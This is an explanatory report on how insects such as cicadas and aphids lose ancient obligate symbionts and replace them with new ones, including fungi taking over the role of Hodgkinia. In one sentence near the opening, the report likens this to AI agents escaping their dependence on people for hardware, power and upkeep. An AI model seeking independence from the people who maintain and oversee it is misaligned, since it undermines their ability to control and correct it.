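# Symbiont replacement in insects as evidence that obligate dependence can be escaped

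## What does an insect get from an obligate symbiont, and why is the tie hard to break?

In symbiont replacement, a line of insects loses a microbe it has inherited for a very long time, and a different microbe takes over its role. These microbes are endosymbionts, or symbionts for short, which are bacteria or fungi that live inside the body of a host insect, here usually inside its cells. A symbiont is obligate if its host cannot survive or reproduce normally in nature without it. Gil and Latorre (2019), in *Unity Makes Strength*, cite estimates that around 15% of insects live with bacteria of this kind.

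Many of the partnerships are also very old. Bennett and Moran (2015), in *Heritable symbiosis*, estimate that aphids acquired the bacterium *Buchnera aphidicola* about 150 million years ago (other estimates run from 100 to 200 million) and report that almost all of the 5,000 or so aphid species still have it. They compare entering such a partnership to falling down a rabbit hole, because it is generally irreversible. Yet a few aphids, and some cicadas and weevils, have changed partners. These cases bear on whether an organism can escape a dependence that looks permanent, and on what would count as escape. A similar question arises for AI agents, which currently depend on people for hardware, power and upkeep.

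### What the food lacks

Insects usually keep a symbiont because their diet lacks nutrients they need. Animals cannot make the "essential" amino acids, which are building blocks of protein, so they must get them from food or microbes. Aphids, whiteflies and mealybugs drink almost nothing but phloem sap, the fluid that carries sugar through a plant. It is rich in carbohydrate but has little or none of these amino acids and too little of some vitamins. Cicadas and spittlebugs feed on xylem sap, which is even poorer and contains mostly minerals and inorganic compounds, with little sugar. Blood lacks B vitamins, which tsetse flies and lice get from their bacteria.

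*Trading amino acids at the aphid–Buchnera symbiotic interface* (Feng, Edwards and colleagues, 2019) describes how the aphid provides non-essential amino acids, which its Buchnera bacteria turn into the essential ones it needs. Insects with varied diets can also depend on symbionts. Cockroaches and carpenter ants eat almost anything and still have obligate bacteria, which store and recycle nitrogen for periods when the insects' food contains too little of it.

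Beetles in particular need large amounts of the amino acid tyrosine, because its derivatives harden and darken their outer shell, the cuticle, and insects cannot make tyrosine from scratch. The saw-toothed grain beetle, studied by Krüsemer, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) in *Experimental Sodalis infection eliminates ancient insect symbiont*, has a symbiont that makes a precursor, which the beetle converts into tyrosine. The cereal weevil *Sitophilus oryzae* lives entirely on grain, which is rich in carbohydrate but lacks vitamins and amino acids. Its symbiont, *Sodalis pierantonius*, provides tyrosine and a related amino acid, phenylalanine. According to Galambos, Parisot and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-transcriptomics on microdissected cells reveals functional specialisation of symbiont-bearing-cells and contrasted responses*, the bacteria multiply rapidly in the young adult while the cuticle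 is forming. Once the cuticle is finished, the weevil destroys and recycles the bacteria, except those in the ovaries, which pass to the next generation.

### Housing and inheritance

Symbionts of this kind live in specialised host cells called bacteriocytes, which in many insects group together into an organ, the bacteriome. A single aphid bacteriocyte holds thousands of *Buchnera*, each wrapped in a membrane that the host makes. The aphid's bacteriomes lie beside the ovarioles, the tubes in which its eggs and embryos develop, so the bacteria have only a short distance to travel. *Developmental Origin and Evolution of Bacteriocytes in the Aphid–Buchnera Symbiosis* describes how the mother's bacteria enter the very young embryo through an opening at its rear. Passage from mother to offspring, usually through the egg, is called vertical transmission.

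*Vertical Transmission at the Pathogen-Symbiont Interface* reports that strains of the bacterium *Serratia symbiotica* that normally live in the aphid gut can get into embryos, but a laboratory strain of *E. coli* cannot. So the host's anatomy keeps out some potential symbionts, though evidently not all.

Vertical transmission ties the partners' fortunes together, because a bacterium's descendants can persist only through the host's daughters. It also isolates the bacterium from other bacteria, and this isolation causes most of the effects described below.

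### How the symbiont's genome shrinks

A symbiont lineage that has long lived inside hosts loses most of its genes, a process biologists call genome reduction. Latorre and Manzano-Marín, in *Dissecting genome reduction and trait loss in insect endosymbionts*, trace it to relaxed selection and repeated bottlenecks, made worse by the lack of genetic exchange.

Inside a host cell, conditions are steady and food is supplied, so selection on many of the bacterium's genes is relaxed. A mutation that disables a gene for coping with the outside world, or for making something the host already provides, no longer harms the bacterium, and the gene eventually disappears.

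The bottleneck recurs with every egg. About 1,800 *Buchnera* cells pass into each one, but *Ultra-accurate sequencing reveals an extreme transmission bottleneck in a deep-sea clam symbiosis*, a preprint by Mirchandani, Pepper-Tunick and colleagues (2026), cites genetic work that puts the effective population inside an aphid at only 10 to 20 genomes. The effective population is the size at which chance alone would produce the observed shifts in gene frequency. In a population that small, random changes in gene frequency, called genetic drift, can outweigh selection and spread a slightly harmful mutation to every member.

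Free-living bacteria can repair broken genes through recombination, in which they take up DNA from other bacteria and swap a broken stretch for a working one. A symbiont confined to one line of insects seldom meets another strain, and many symbionts have also lost the genes for recombination and DNA repair.

Together, the bottleneck and the isolation cause Muller's ratchet, which *Mutational Meltdown in Primary Endosymbionts* describes in these bacteria. If the symbionts in a population carry different numbers of harmful mutations, those with the fewest will eventually, by chance, leave no descendants. Recombination could rebuild a cleaner genome from two that are damaged in different places, but without it the best remaining genome has one more mutation than the previous best. As this repeats, damage accumulates, and selection cannot purge it because no undamaged version remains to favour.

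The host's evolution speeds the symbiont's gene loss. An insect with a poorly working symbiont does better if it can compensate, and once it does, the symbiont's version of the gene is redundant and can also be lost. In mealybugs and psyllids (another group of sap-feeders), the symbionts have lost most of the genes for building their own cell envelope, and the insects carry genes for building it that are highly active in their bacteriocytes. Bennett and Moran think this cycle explains why obligate symbionts have the smallest genomes of any cellular organisms, often under 300 genes and sometimes under 150. In some cicada species, the symbiont *Hodgkinia* has gone further and split into several lineages.

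*Buchnera* in the pea aphid has lost most of its ancestral genes but kept those for making essential amino acids, since mothers whose symbionts stopped making them would leave fewer young. Some gall-feeding aphids, however, have *Buchnera* that no longer make certain nutrients, probably because a gall enriches the sap, and those aphids may now be unable to return to a broader range of food. Accumulated mutations have also made *Buchnera*'s proteins very sensitive to heat, and *Extended genomes* suggests that the bacterium may therefore limit where its aphids can live. A host limited in this way might benefit from a new symbiont, although whether decay leads to replacement is a separate question.

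Mirchandani and colleagues estimated a bottleneck of about eight symbiont genomes per generation in a deep-sea clam, at least as tight as the aphid's. Yet after some 70 to 80 million years, the clam's symbiont still has a genome of about 1.2 million DNA letters, roughly twice that of the largest *Buchnera*. They suggest this is because the clam's bacteria occasionally move between hosts and recombine. The bottleneck estimate rests on 20 genetic variants from one animal, so I would not rely on the exact figure, but the comparison fits the view that isolation causes much of the damage to symbiont genomes. The age of the partnership also matters. The cereal weevil's partnership with *Sodalis pierantonius* is only about 30,000 years old, and the bacterium still has genes for a flagellum (a swimming tail) and for cell-wall components that old symbionts tend to lose.

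### Why the host cannot simply let go

Aphids have come to depend on *Buchnera* for their development as well as for nutrients. Females that lose it to heat, antibiotics or old age produce few or no offspring, even when their food contains all the nutrients they need. Bennett and Moran attribute this to mutations that aphids have accumulated over 150 million years, which were harmless while *Buchnera* was present but may be harmful without it.

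This kind of addiction can start without any benefit to the host, as long as the symbiont is constantly present. Bennett and Moran point out that hosts can become dependent even on *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that manipulates its hosts' reproduction for its own spread. In the theoretical preprint *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026) argue that conditions in obligate symbioses usually favour exploitation of the host. The fact that a host would die without its symbiont is therefore poor evidence that acquiring it made the host better off.

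*The evolution of host-symbiont dependence* (Fisher, Henry and colleagues, 2017) gathered experiments on 106 pairings of hosts and bacteria, many involving insects, and measured dependence as the fitness a host lost when researchers removed its symbiont. Hosts lost 52% on average when the symbiont was vertically transmitted and 21% when they picked it up from their surroundings or from other hosts. For vertically transmitted symbionts that supply nutrients, the average loss was 61%.

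The same data fit less well with the "rabbit hole" idea that hosts become steadily more dependent over time. Among the 54 pairings for which Fisher and colleagues could find an age, older partnerships did not show significantly greater dependence. Ages are hard to estimate, and the sample leaves out hosts whose symbionts nobody has managed to remove, which are probably among the most dependent. The result does not refute the rabbit hole idea, but it is a reason not to infer how dependent a host is from the age of the partnership.

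### What "obligate" runs together

So far "obligate" has described the host's need for the symbiont. People also use the word for the symbiont's need for the host, and often take it to imply that no other microbe would do. These are separate properties. *A Multidimensional Framework for Understanding Microbial Mutualisms* (2025) scores the dependence of host and microbe independently, then assesses how many kinds of microbe could fill the role.

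Aphids and *Buchnera* need each other. Aphids also carry *Hamiltonella defensa*, a bacterium that can protect them against parasitic wasps. They can live without it, but it exists mostly inside insects and may be unable to live without a host. The dependence is reversed in the coconut rhinoceros beetle, whose larvae need gut microbes to digest their woody food. The larvae take in these microbes with the food, and the microbes can live without the beetle.

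The hardest of the three to settle by observation is whether another microbe could do the job. Finding the same symbiont in every individual shows only that no other is there now, and the framework paper warns against treating a constant partner as an indispensable one. Experiments are better evidence, and they tend to show that another microbe can do the job in part. In *Symbiotic Escherichia coli strains can better colonize host stinkbugs*, researchers gave the stinkbug *Plautia stali* strains of *E. coli* evolved or engineered in the laboratory. About as many young reached adulthood as with several of the insect's natural symbionts, though fewer than with the one universal on the Japanese mainland, and the adults laid fewer eggs.

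Whether a host can live without its symbiont also depends on its environment. Researchers can rid cereal weevils of *Sodalis* by heat treatment and rear them without it, and many beetles survive in the laboratory without the symbionts that supply their tyrosine. A pale, soft beetle in a warm jar of grain faces no predators and little risk of drying out. Outdoors it faces predators and a greater risk of drying out, so this report defines obligate symbionts by the host's dependence on them in nature.

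### Needing a partner and needing a function

The most important distinction for escape is between dependence on a particular partner and dependence on a function, which any capable partner could perform. An *Aedes* mosquito larva dies without gut microbes but hardly depends on any one species. One species usually dominates the gut, and which one varies widely, even among larvae from the same container of water. The leading explanation is that the dominant species keeps pathogens out, so almost any microbe able to fill the space will serve. An aphid in an ordinary population depends on both the function and the partner, because it needs essential amino acids and only *Buchnera* is there to make them.

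An insect lineage can lose an obligate symbiont with or without replacing it. In replacement, a new symbiont takes over the old one's role. This ends the insect's dependence on the old partner, though the insect may still need the function it provided. In loss without replacement, no other microbe takes over. Krüsemer and colleagues give two ways this can happen. The insect can move to a better diet, or it can gain the missing ability itself, for example by acquiring genes from another organism.

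A lineage can also add a partner and keep the old one. If each supplies part of what the host requires, the two are co-obligate symbionts, and this can look like a replacement in progress. The cedar aphid *Cinara cedri* needs both its badly reduced *Buchnera* and a healthier-looking *Serratia symbiotica*, although an early proposal was that *Serratia* was replacing *Buchnera*. As Gil and Latorre recount, the genomes show that *Buchnera* has kept only the genes for the first step in making the amino acid tryptophan, and *Serratia* only those for the remaining steps, so neither can make tryptophan alone. Gil and Latorre trace the partnership to an ancestral *Buchnera* in this branch of the aphids, which lost the ability to make riboflavin, a B vitamin.

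## How do we know that cicadas replaced a symbiont, and how many times?

Cicadas, like the cedar aphid, inherit two bacteria that each make part of what the insect needs. A common ancestor of cicadas, spittlebugs, leafhoppers and planthoppers acquired *Sulcia muelleri* about 260 million years ago. *Sulcia* makes eight of the ten essential amino acids, and *Hodgkinia cicadicola* makes the other two, histidine and methionine, as well as the vitamins riboflavin and cobalamin (B12). The xylem sap that cicadas drink has too little of any of these, so the insect needs both bacteria. *Segregation of endosymbionts in complex symbiotic system of cicadas* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that *Sulcia* lives in the outer cells of the bacteriome and *Hodgkinia* in the middle.

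According to Gil and Latorre, *Hodgkinia* itself replaced an older partner of *Sulcia* in cicadas, the bacterium *Zinderia*, which some spittlebugs still carry. In many cicadas, a fungus has since taken over the role of *Hodgkinia*, which has disappeared. Biologists inferred the fungal replacement by surveying which cicadas carry which microbes, then comparing the insects' family tree with that of their fungi.

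### How *Hodgkinia* came apart

The *Hodgkinia* genome usually has fewer than 150,000 base pairs and fewer than 200 genes. In some cicadas it has stayed in one piece. The North American *Diceroprocta semicincta* and the South American *Tettigades ulnaria* diverged more than 60 million years ago, and their *Hodgkinia* still have nearly the same genes.

In other cicadas, *Hodgkinia* has split into several lineages that can only make the nutrients the cicada needs together. Suppose a mutation disables a histidine gene in one *Hodgkinia* cell, and its descendants survive because their neighbours make enough histidine for all of them. If the neighbours later lose a vitamin gene that those descendants still have, the cicada needs both groups of cells, where either would once have been enough. More gene losses can divide the work further.

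Campbell, Łukasik and colleagues (2017), in *Idiosyncratic Genome Degradation in a Bacterial Endosymbiont of Periodical Cicadas*, compared *Hodgkinia* across all seven species of *Magicicada*, the North American cicadas that emerge every 13 or 17 years. In each species the genome had broken into at least 20 circles of DNA, some of them in separate cells. The smallest circles carried a single gene. The circles from each species totalled 1.2 to 1.7 million letters, roughly ten times the length of an unbroken *Hodgkinia* genome. Together they still held 135 to 145 of the 186 genes known from other cicadas' *Hodgkinia*. Some of the missing genes may be present but unrecognised, because *Hodgkinia* genes change so fast.

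The breakage differed between species. Campbell and colleagues scored how well the circles in two cicadas matched, from 0 for no shared genes to 1 for identical gene content and length. Pairs of species that had separated within the last 50,000 years averaged 0.80, and species about four million years apart averaged 0.29. The unbroken genomes of *Diceroprocta* and *Tettigades ulnaria*, which separated more than 60 million years ago, scored 0.88. The number of copies of each gene also varied widely between groups of *Magicicada* species. If splitting helped the cicadas, one would expect their *Hodgkinia* to have settled on similar proportions of gene copies, so the team concluded that the process is random and does not benefit the host.

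After *Hodgkinia* splits into several lineages, each egg needs cells from every one of them. If the rarest lineage makes up a fraction *p* of the *Hodgkinia* population, and a mother passes *n* random cells to each egg, an egg misses that lineage with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In the Chilean cicada *Tettigades chilensis*, which has six lineages, the rarest makes up about 0.8% of the cells. With 500 cells per egg, about one egg in 55 would lack it, and with 1,000 cells, about one in 3,000.

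A year after the *Magicicada* comparison, Campbell, Łukasik and colleagues used microscope images to estimate how many symbiont cells cicada mothers pass to each egg (*Changes in Endosymbiont Complexity Drive Host-Level Compensatory Adaptations in Cicadas*). Eggs of *Tettigades ulnaria*, which has one *Hodgkinia* lineage, received about 4,900 *Hodgkinia* cells on average, those of *T. chilensis* about 12,000, and those of *Magicicada septendecim*, which may have dozens of lineages, about 30,000. The number of *Sulcia* cells did not show a matching increase, so the mothers seem to be compensating for the splitting of *Hodgkinia* in particular. However, there were only five or six counts per species, and only the *Magicicada* figure differed clearly from the rest.

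The extra cells appear to work. The team sequenced marker genes from the eggs and found no egg that lacked any of the lineages those markers could distinguish, although they might have missed an occasional loss. But supplying the cells probably takes a lot of the mother's resources. A cicada lays 400 to 600 eggs, so a *Magicicada* mother must supply roughly 12 to 18 million *Hodgkinia* cells, and must house and feed them or grow more as she lays. Campbell and colleagues also speculate that larger populations give *Hodgkinia* more chances to split again, which would worsen the problem the extra cells compensate for.

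This has gone furthest in periodical cicadas, perhaps because they spend so many years as nymphs. According to National Geographic, a nymph barely grows for most of its time underground and needs little from its symbionts, so harmful mutations can build up without much effect on the host. Short-lived aphids with equally poor symbionts would soon die out. John McCutcheon, a biologist whose laboratory did much of this work, told the magazine that watching *Hodgkinia* was like watching "a slow-motion extinction event".

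### The cicadas without *Hodgkinia*

Most of the Japanese cicada species that researchers have examined have already lost *Hodgkinia*. For *Recurrent symbiont recruitment from fungal parasites in cicadas* (2018), Matsuura, Moriyama and colleagues tested 219 insects from 73 populations, covering 24 of the country's 35 described species. All 24 species had *Sulcia*, but only nine had *Hodgkinia*. The team sequenced the symbionts of six of those nine in depth, and the *Hodgkinia* genome seemed to have fragmented in all six.

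*Hodgkinia* genes are hard to recognise, so the test could have missed them in the 15 species where none were found, but the anatomy makes that unlikely. In the nine species with *Hodgkinia*, it filled a central compartment of each bacteriome unit. In the other 15, the researchers could not make out a separate central compartment, and *Sulcia* occupied the whole inner region.

When researchers dissected those 15 species, they saw many budding, yeast-like cells. DNA identified the cells as fungi closely related to *Ophiocordyceps*, a genus that infects and kills insects, then grows fruiting bodies out of the corpses. Depending on the species, the fungi lived in the fat body (a storage tissue around the bacteriomes), in the sheath of the bacteriome, or in both. None of the 219 insects contained both *Hodgkinia* and the fungus.

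The *Ophiocordyceps* relatives in these cicadas are inherited, so their presence doesn't simply mean that the insects are sick. The fungi turned up in every species that lacked *Hodgkinia*, and they were also in the developing eggs, packed into a ball with *Sulcia*. Huang and colleagues later traced how the fungus reaches the eggs in four species. In the two that have it only in the fat body, it escapes into the insect's blood when the fat body breaks down, while *Sulcia* leaves from the bacteriome. Both then travel to the same end of the egg and enter through the same plug of cells. In the eggs, *Sulcia* cells outnumbered fungal cells by between about four and 24 to one. *Hodgkinia* also uses this route into the egg in the cicadas that still have it.

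Matsuura and colleagues tried to grow the fungi outside the insect, using 53 cicadas from six species. They succeeded only with *Meimuna opalifera*, and even that fungus took weeks to form colonies a few millimetres across. Its genome has about 25 million DNA letters and around 7,000 genes, including complete sets of genes for making all the amino acids and B vitamins, as well as genes for recycling nitrogen. These genes suggest that the fungus can make the histidine and methionine that *Hodgkinia* used to provide, but the researchers did not measure what it supplies to a living cicada. The genome also comes from a single species, whose fungus is probably a recent arrival, and an older fungal partner might have lost some of these abilities.

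The fungus's ancestors may have been parasites of cicadas. Cicada nymphs spend years in damp soil, and of the roughly 240 species of *Ophiocordyceps* and its relatives described in Japan, more than 30 attack cicadas. Before they kill the insect, such fungi multiply in its blood as loose, yeast-like cells that closely resemble the symbionts. Matsuura and colleagues propose that a strain that had become less deadly could have stayed in this form, at first feeding its host by accident. They call the idea speculative and note that getting into the host's eggs would be a serious obstacle.

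### Reading two trees together

A survey shows which microbes each species has today, but biologists need a family tree of the cicadas to work out how those microbes changed over time. *Hodgkinia* lives only in cicadas, and *Origin of an Alternative Genetic Code*, the paper that named it, argued from its presence in several species that it infected a common ancestor and has passed from mother to offspring ever since. If that is right, any cicada species without *Hodgkinia* has lost it. Matsuura and colleagues marked the symbionts on their cicada tree and found the species with and without *Hodgkinia* interspersed in a pattern that required at least three separate losses.

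If a symbiont passes only from mother to offspring, its lineages should divide whenever its hosts' lineages do, and the two trees should match. *Sulcia* serves as a check on this reasoning, and its tree matched the cicada tree closely. Some of that agreement arises because the cicada tree came from mitochondrial DNA, which also passes through the mother. The fungal tree matched the cicada tree only in places.

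An invented example with four cicada species, A, B, C and D, shows why the mismatch matters. A is most closely related to B, and C to D, which biologists write as ((A,B),(C,D)), with each pair of brackets enclosing a branch of the family tree. The two pairs separated 20 million years ago, A from B 8 million years ago, and C from D 6 million years ago. Each species has a fungal symbiont, labelled with the same letter in lower case, and parasitic fungi P, Q, R and S live in the soil.

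The common ancestor of all four cicadas may have acquired one fungus that its descendants inherited, or each species may have acquired its own fungus from the soil long after the species separated. These two histories would leave different evidence.

| | One early acquisition | Four later acquisitions |
|---|---|---|
| Fungal tree | ((a,b),(c,d)), the same shape as the cicadas' | (((a,P),(c,Q)),((b,R),(d,S))) |
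| Position of the parasites | Outside the group of symbionts | Scattered among the symbionts |
| Age of the fungal splits | 20, 8 and 6 million years, like the cicadas' | Each symbiont parted from its nearest parasite about 3 million years ago |

In the right-hand column, fungus *a* and parasite P share an ancestor that lived 3 million years ago. P still kills cicadas, so that ancestor probably did too, and cicada A cannot have had its present fungus for longer than 3 million years. By then A and B had been separate species for 5 million years, so they cannot have inherited their fungi from a common ancestor.

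To test whether cicadas inherited their fungi from a shared ancestor, we need to compare the dates of the splits as well as the shapes of the two trees. Four species can form a branching tree in only 15 ways, so two trees of this size could match by chance. The trees could also match without shared inheritance if closely related cicadas caught closely related fungi, which might happen because their bodies and habits are alike. In that case, the fungal splits would be younger than the cicadas' splits. In real cicadas, age estimates do put the fungal lineages later than the corresponding cicada lineages.

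The Japanese cicadas show both patterns. Within the genera *Graptopsaltria* and *Cryptotympana*, and among three *Meimuna* species, the fungi are related to one another in the same way as their hosts, which matches the left-hand column. But the fungus of a fourth *Meimuna* species, *M. opalifera*, is very closely related to a parasite, *Ophiocordyceps longissima*. The *M. opalifera* fungus is also the only one the team could culture, which makes sense if it left the soil recently and has had less time to lose what it needs to live outside an insect.

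Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on Symbiotic Systems of Cicadas Provides New Insights*, found an especially clear case of symbiont replacement in an unnamed species of *Tanna*. This insect is next to *Tanna japonensis* in both the cicada tree and the *Sulcia* tree, and the two species' *Sulcia* marker genes are 99.4% identical. Its fungus, however, groups with cicada parasites and with the fungi of two distantly related cicadas, *Mogannia conica* and *Meimuna mongolica*. The simplest explanation is that an ancestor of this *Tanna* replaced one *Ophiocordyceps* fungus with another while continuing to pass down the same *Sulcia*.

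It is harder to tell whether a given fungus replaced *Hodgkinia* or an earlier fungus. In the invented example, the four recent fungi could mean that cicadas lost *Hodgkinia* four separate times. They could also mean that the common ancestor replaced *Hodgkinia* with a fungus that left no trace, and that each of the four species later replaced that fungus. The first history takes four changes and the second takes five, so a biologist who minimises the number of changes will prefer the first. A biologist who thinks that cicadas lose *Hodgkinia* far less easily than they exchange one fungus for another may prefer the second. Both would agree that cicadas acquired new fungi repeatedly, but the first would count four losses of *Hodgkinia* and the second would count one.

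### Why the counts have risen

On their evolutionary trees, Matsuura's team marked three changes from *Hodgkinia* to a fungus and three from one fungus to another. They described these as minimum figures, and later work has found more of both kinds.

Huang and colleagues cite an analysis that found five changes from *Hodgkinia* and seven from one fungus to another. *Symbionts in Hodgkinia-free cicadas and their implications for co-evolution* (2023), by Wenzhe Zhang and colleagues, then examined two related groups of cicadas in which the fungus also lives in the bacteriome. According to Luo (2023), in a news report from the researchers' university titled *The Insect Systematics and Diversity Team Has Made new Progress*, that work raised the count of changes from *Hodgkinia* to at least six. *Dataset for co-phylogenetic analysis of Cicadas and their symbionts* (2025) gives the highest figures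 in its abstract, with at least seven losses of *Hodgkinia* and at least 18 changes between fungi.

| Source of the count | Fungus for *Hodgkinia* | Fungus for fungus |
|---|---|---|
| Matsuura and colleagues | At least 3 | At least 3 |
| Analysis cited by Huang and colleagues | 5 | 7 |
| Work described by Luo | At least 6 | At least 7 |
| *Dataset for co-phylogenetic analysis of Cicadas and their symbionts* | At least 7 | At least 18 |

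These numbers should not be added together, since the later counts presumably include many of the same events. A minimum count tends to grow as researchers examine more species, so the rise does not mean that the earlier figures were shown to be wrong. Suppose that cicadas A and B both lack *Hodgkinia*, which a single loss in their common ancestor would explain. Researchers then find a close relative of A that still has *Hodgkinia*, and its line split from A's after A's line had split from B's. A and B must then have lost theirs separately, because a cicada that has lost *Hodgkinia* has no obvious way to get it back. As long as the tree stays the same, adding species can raise the minimum number of losses but never lower it.

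Two fungal symbionts may look like each other's closest relatives until someone sequences a parasitic fungus that falls between them. Most cicadas and *Ophiocordyceps* fungi live in the tropics and subtropics, where surveys are sparse, and the Japanese study covered only 24 of more than 3,000 known cicada species. Fungal symbionts are not limited to Japanese cicadas. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021) reported yeast-like fungi in most cicada species in *Structural diversity of symbionts and related cellular mechanisms underlying vertical symbiont transmission*.

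Matsuura and colleagues built their cicada tree from mitochondrial genes, using 14,733 aligned DNA positions. Mitochondrial genes are inherited together, so they record only one line of descent, which can differ from the history of the species if, for example, two species once interbred. The 2025 dataset includes 322 genes from the cicadas' main genome, with 110,724 letters, which provide many partly independent records of that history. A more reliable host tree can place a species on a different branch and so add or remove an inferred symbiont replacement.

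It is unclear how much of the increase from seven fungal exchanges to 18 comes from extra species and how much from better trees. The deposited files contain cicada genes but no finished trees, and the number of exchanges depends just as much on the fungi. To check the figure, someone would have to rebuild the fungal tree from raw sequences stored elsewhere. The studies agree that the changes happened repeatedly, but the figure of 18 deserves less confidence until it is checked.

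The dataset's abstract also reports that *Hodgkinia* infected the common ancestor of cicadas and diversified along with them, rather than infecting cicadas several separate times. *Hodgkinia* genomes differ so much between cicadas that one might suspect separate infections. In that case, some cicadas without *Hodgkinia* might never have had it, and counting them as losses would be wrong. A single ancestral infection fits both the argument of the paper that named *Hodgkinia* and the way its genome has broken down differently even among close relatives.

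### Which came first, the loss or the newcomer?

We can trace a replacement only to a branch of a phylogenetic tree, and that branch may cover millions of years. The trees don't show whether the cicadas lost *Hodgkinia* before or after they gained a fungus. They also include only the lineages that survived, so any cicada lineages that lost *Hodgkinia* and died out are missing, which matters for any estimate of how often replacement succeeds.

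Cicadas' nutritional needs give some reason to think that the fungus arrived before *Hodgkinia* was lost. A cicada without *Hodgkinia* or a substitute would lack histidine, methionine and two vitamins, and could hardly survive on xylem sap long enough to acquire a new symbiont. But *Hodgkinia* could have been working badly long before the fungus arrived, which may have made the fungus more useful or easier to keep. A summary of a cicada research project on Grantome, a database of research grants, lists among its open questions whether the breakdown or loss of an old symbiont lets a new one in.

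If the fungus came first, some cicadas must have carried both symbionts for a time. Matsuura's team found no such insect, but this is weak evidence against an overlap. If an overlap lasts 100,000 years and a lineage goes through one every 10 million years, about one lineage in a hundred would be in an overlap today. A survey of 24 species would probably include none of them.

The link between decay and replacement is also hard to test. *Hodgkinia* had apparently fragmented in all six Japanese species where researchers examined its genome closely, so fragmentation is common among surviving *Hodgkinia*. We don't know whether it had also fragmented in the lineages that replaced it, because those genomes no longer exist. *Magicicada* has some of the most fragmented *Hodgkinia* on record and still depends on it. So severe fragmentation does not lead quickly to replacement, even in an insect that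 spends 13 or 17 years in soil, where it could encounter parasitic fungi.

*Dataset for co-phylogenetic analysis of Cicadas and their symbionts* may describe a replacement in progress. Its abstract reports direct evidence that a badly degraded *Hodgkinia* moved inside the cells of *Sulcia* (which it calls by the newer name *Karelsulcia*) while a fungus was replacing *Hodgkinia*, and describes the move as a search for refuge. This is plausible because another bacterium, *Arsenophonus*, lives inside *Sulcia* in the leafhopper *Macrosteles laevis* and passes to the next generation with it, according to Huang and colleagues. Microscopy could establish that *Hodgkinia* also lives inside *Sulcia*. To show that this is a stage in its replacement, researchers would also need to find the fungus established in the same insects, an overlap that the Japanese survey did not find.

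## Why have most aphids kept Buchnera while a few replaced it?

Many cicada lineages have lost *Hodgkinia*, but biologists know of only two groups of aphids that have lost *Buchnera*. *Buchnera* has lived in aphids for at least 100 million years and has lost most of its genes, so neither a recent partnership nor an intact genome can explain the difference.

*Buchnera* provides most aphids with the B vitamins riboflavin and biotin as well as essential amino acids. *Functional and Evolutionary Analysis of the Genome of an Obligate Fungal Symbiont* (Vogel and Moran, 2013) reports that about a tenth of the *Buchnera* genome consists of genes for making essential amino acids. The aphid carries out some of the final steps of amino acid synthesis itself, partly with genes that its ancestors acquired from other bacteria.

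Most living aphids have *Buchnera* as their only obligate symbiont. A minority also need a second, co-obligate symbiont (a "helper"). In the two exceptional groups, a newer symbiont has replaced *Buchnera* and taken over its functions.

### Which gene losses lead to a helper

For a long time, most of what biologists knew about *Buchnera* came from the Aphidinae, the subfamily that contains about 60% of aphid species and most of the pests. In *Co-obligate symbioses have repeatedly evolved across aphids*, Manzano-Marín, Coeur d'acier and colleagues (2023) sequenced the symbionts of 25 species from nine subfamilies and re-examined 20 symbiont genomes that others had sequenced. They also searched for a bacterial marker gene in 223 aphid samples from 147 species to see whether related aphids consistently had the same symbionts.

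The team concluded that aphids had acquired helpers at least six separate times. The table lists the six lineages and what each helper appears able to provide, judging by its genes.

| Aphids | Helper | What the helper can provide |
|---|---|---|
| Lachninae, a subfamily that includes the cedar aphid | Usually *Serratia symbiotica*, sometimes another bacterium | Riboflavin and biotin, and in some species the last steps in making tryptophan |
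| *Periphyllus* | *Serratia symbiotica* | Riboflavin, biotin, tryptophan and histidine |
| Siphini | *Serratia symbiotica* | Riboflavin and biotin |
| *Anoecia* | A relative of *Fukatsuia symbiotica* | Riboflavin, and some of the steps in making biotin |
| The sycamore aphid, *Drepanosiphum platanoidis* | A relative of *Sodalis* | Riboflavin and biotin |
| The walnut aphid, *Panaphis juglandis* | *Serratia symbiotica* | Riboflavin |

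Manzano-Marín's team estimated that at least 11.4% of aphid species have a helper symbiont. They counted all the known species in the lineages where they inferred one, so the estimate depends on the few sampled species being typical of their relatives.

Whether an aphid needs a second symbiont depends far more on which genes *Buchnera* loses than on how many. On the branch leading to the walnut aphid, *Buchnera* lost only 18 genes, but eight of them helped make essential amino acids or B vitamins, and this aphid now needs *Serratia*. Related aphids in the subfamilies Calaphidinae and Phyllaphidinae have *Buchnera* genomes of under 450,000 base pairs, as small as those in the Lachninae, but they have no second symbiont because their *Buchnera* kept the genes for the nutrients the host needs.

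The subfamily Hormaphidinae contains another example of heavy gene loss without a helper symbiont. The last common ancestor of all living *Buchnera* had at least 653 protein-coding genes, but the *Buchnera* of two species in this subfamily have only about 450. More than a quarter of each genome contains no recognisable gene. Manzano-Marín and colleagues found that the remaining genes still meet the aphids' needs. A host may never be worse off if its symbiont loses a gene for building the symbiont's own cell wall, but the loss of a single riboflavin gene can leave the host short of that vitamin.

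It is less clear whether a helper arrives before or after the critical gene disappears. One proposal is that facultative symbionts, which the host can live without, start the process. If an aphid line already has a *Serratia* that makes riboflavin, *Buchnera* can lose its own riboflavin genes without harming the host, which then needs both bacteria. Manzano-Marín's team doubts that facultative symbionts speed up this gene loss. In their survey, 56% of the Aphidinae samples contained at least one facultative symbiont, but they found no helper in that subfamily, and its *Buchnera* have some of the largest genomes. *Buchnera* has also kept losing genes in aphids where it is the only obligate symbiont. The team thinks *Buchnera* loses genes with or without other symbionts, and that once a useful function fails, any capable bacterium that is present can take it over.

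This is good evidence that an occasional symbiont does not speed up gene loss, but it does not show that *Buchnera* lost its genes before the second symbiont arrived. A facultative symbiont usually infects only some members of a species. If *Buchnera* lost its riboflavin genes, aphids without the second symbiont would still be harmed, so selection would keep acting against the loss. That selection would be weaker in an aphid line in which every daughter inherits *Serratia*. Since an aphid with no source of riboflavin would probably leave few descendants, the second symbiont may often have been present when the genes were lost, even if it did not contribute to the loss.

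In some aphids, *Buchnera* has lost genes for making a nutrient, and no known symbiont makes up for the loss. The walnut aphid's *Buchnera* lacks a gene for making arginine, the sycamore aphid's cannot make histidine, and neither aphid's second symbiont can make the missing nutrient. In two gall-forming aphids, *Eriosoma grossulariae* and *Tetraneura ulmi*, *Buchnera* has lost biotin genes, and neither aphid has a known second symbiont. The researchers suggest that the aphids may get these nutrients from their particular diet or make them with genes acquired from other bacteria. The walnut and sycamore aphids could also have a third, undetected symbiont, but microscopy has found only two kinds of bacteria in them. Some aphids may therefore have stopped needing a symbiont for one nutrient while still relying on *Buchnera* for the rest.

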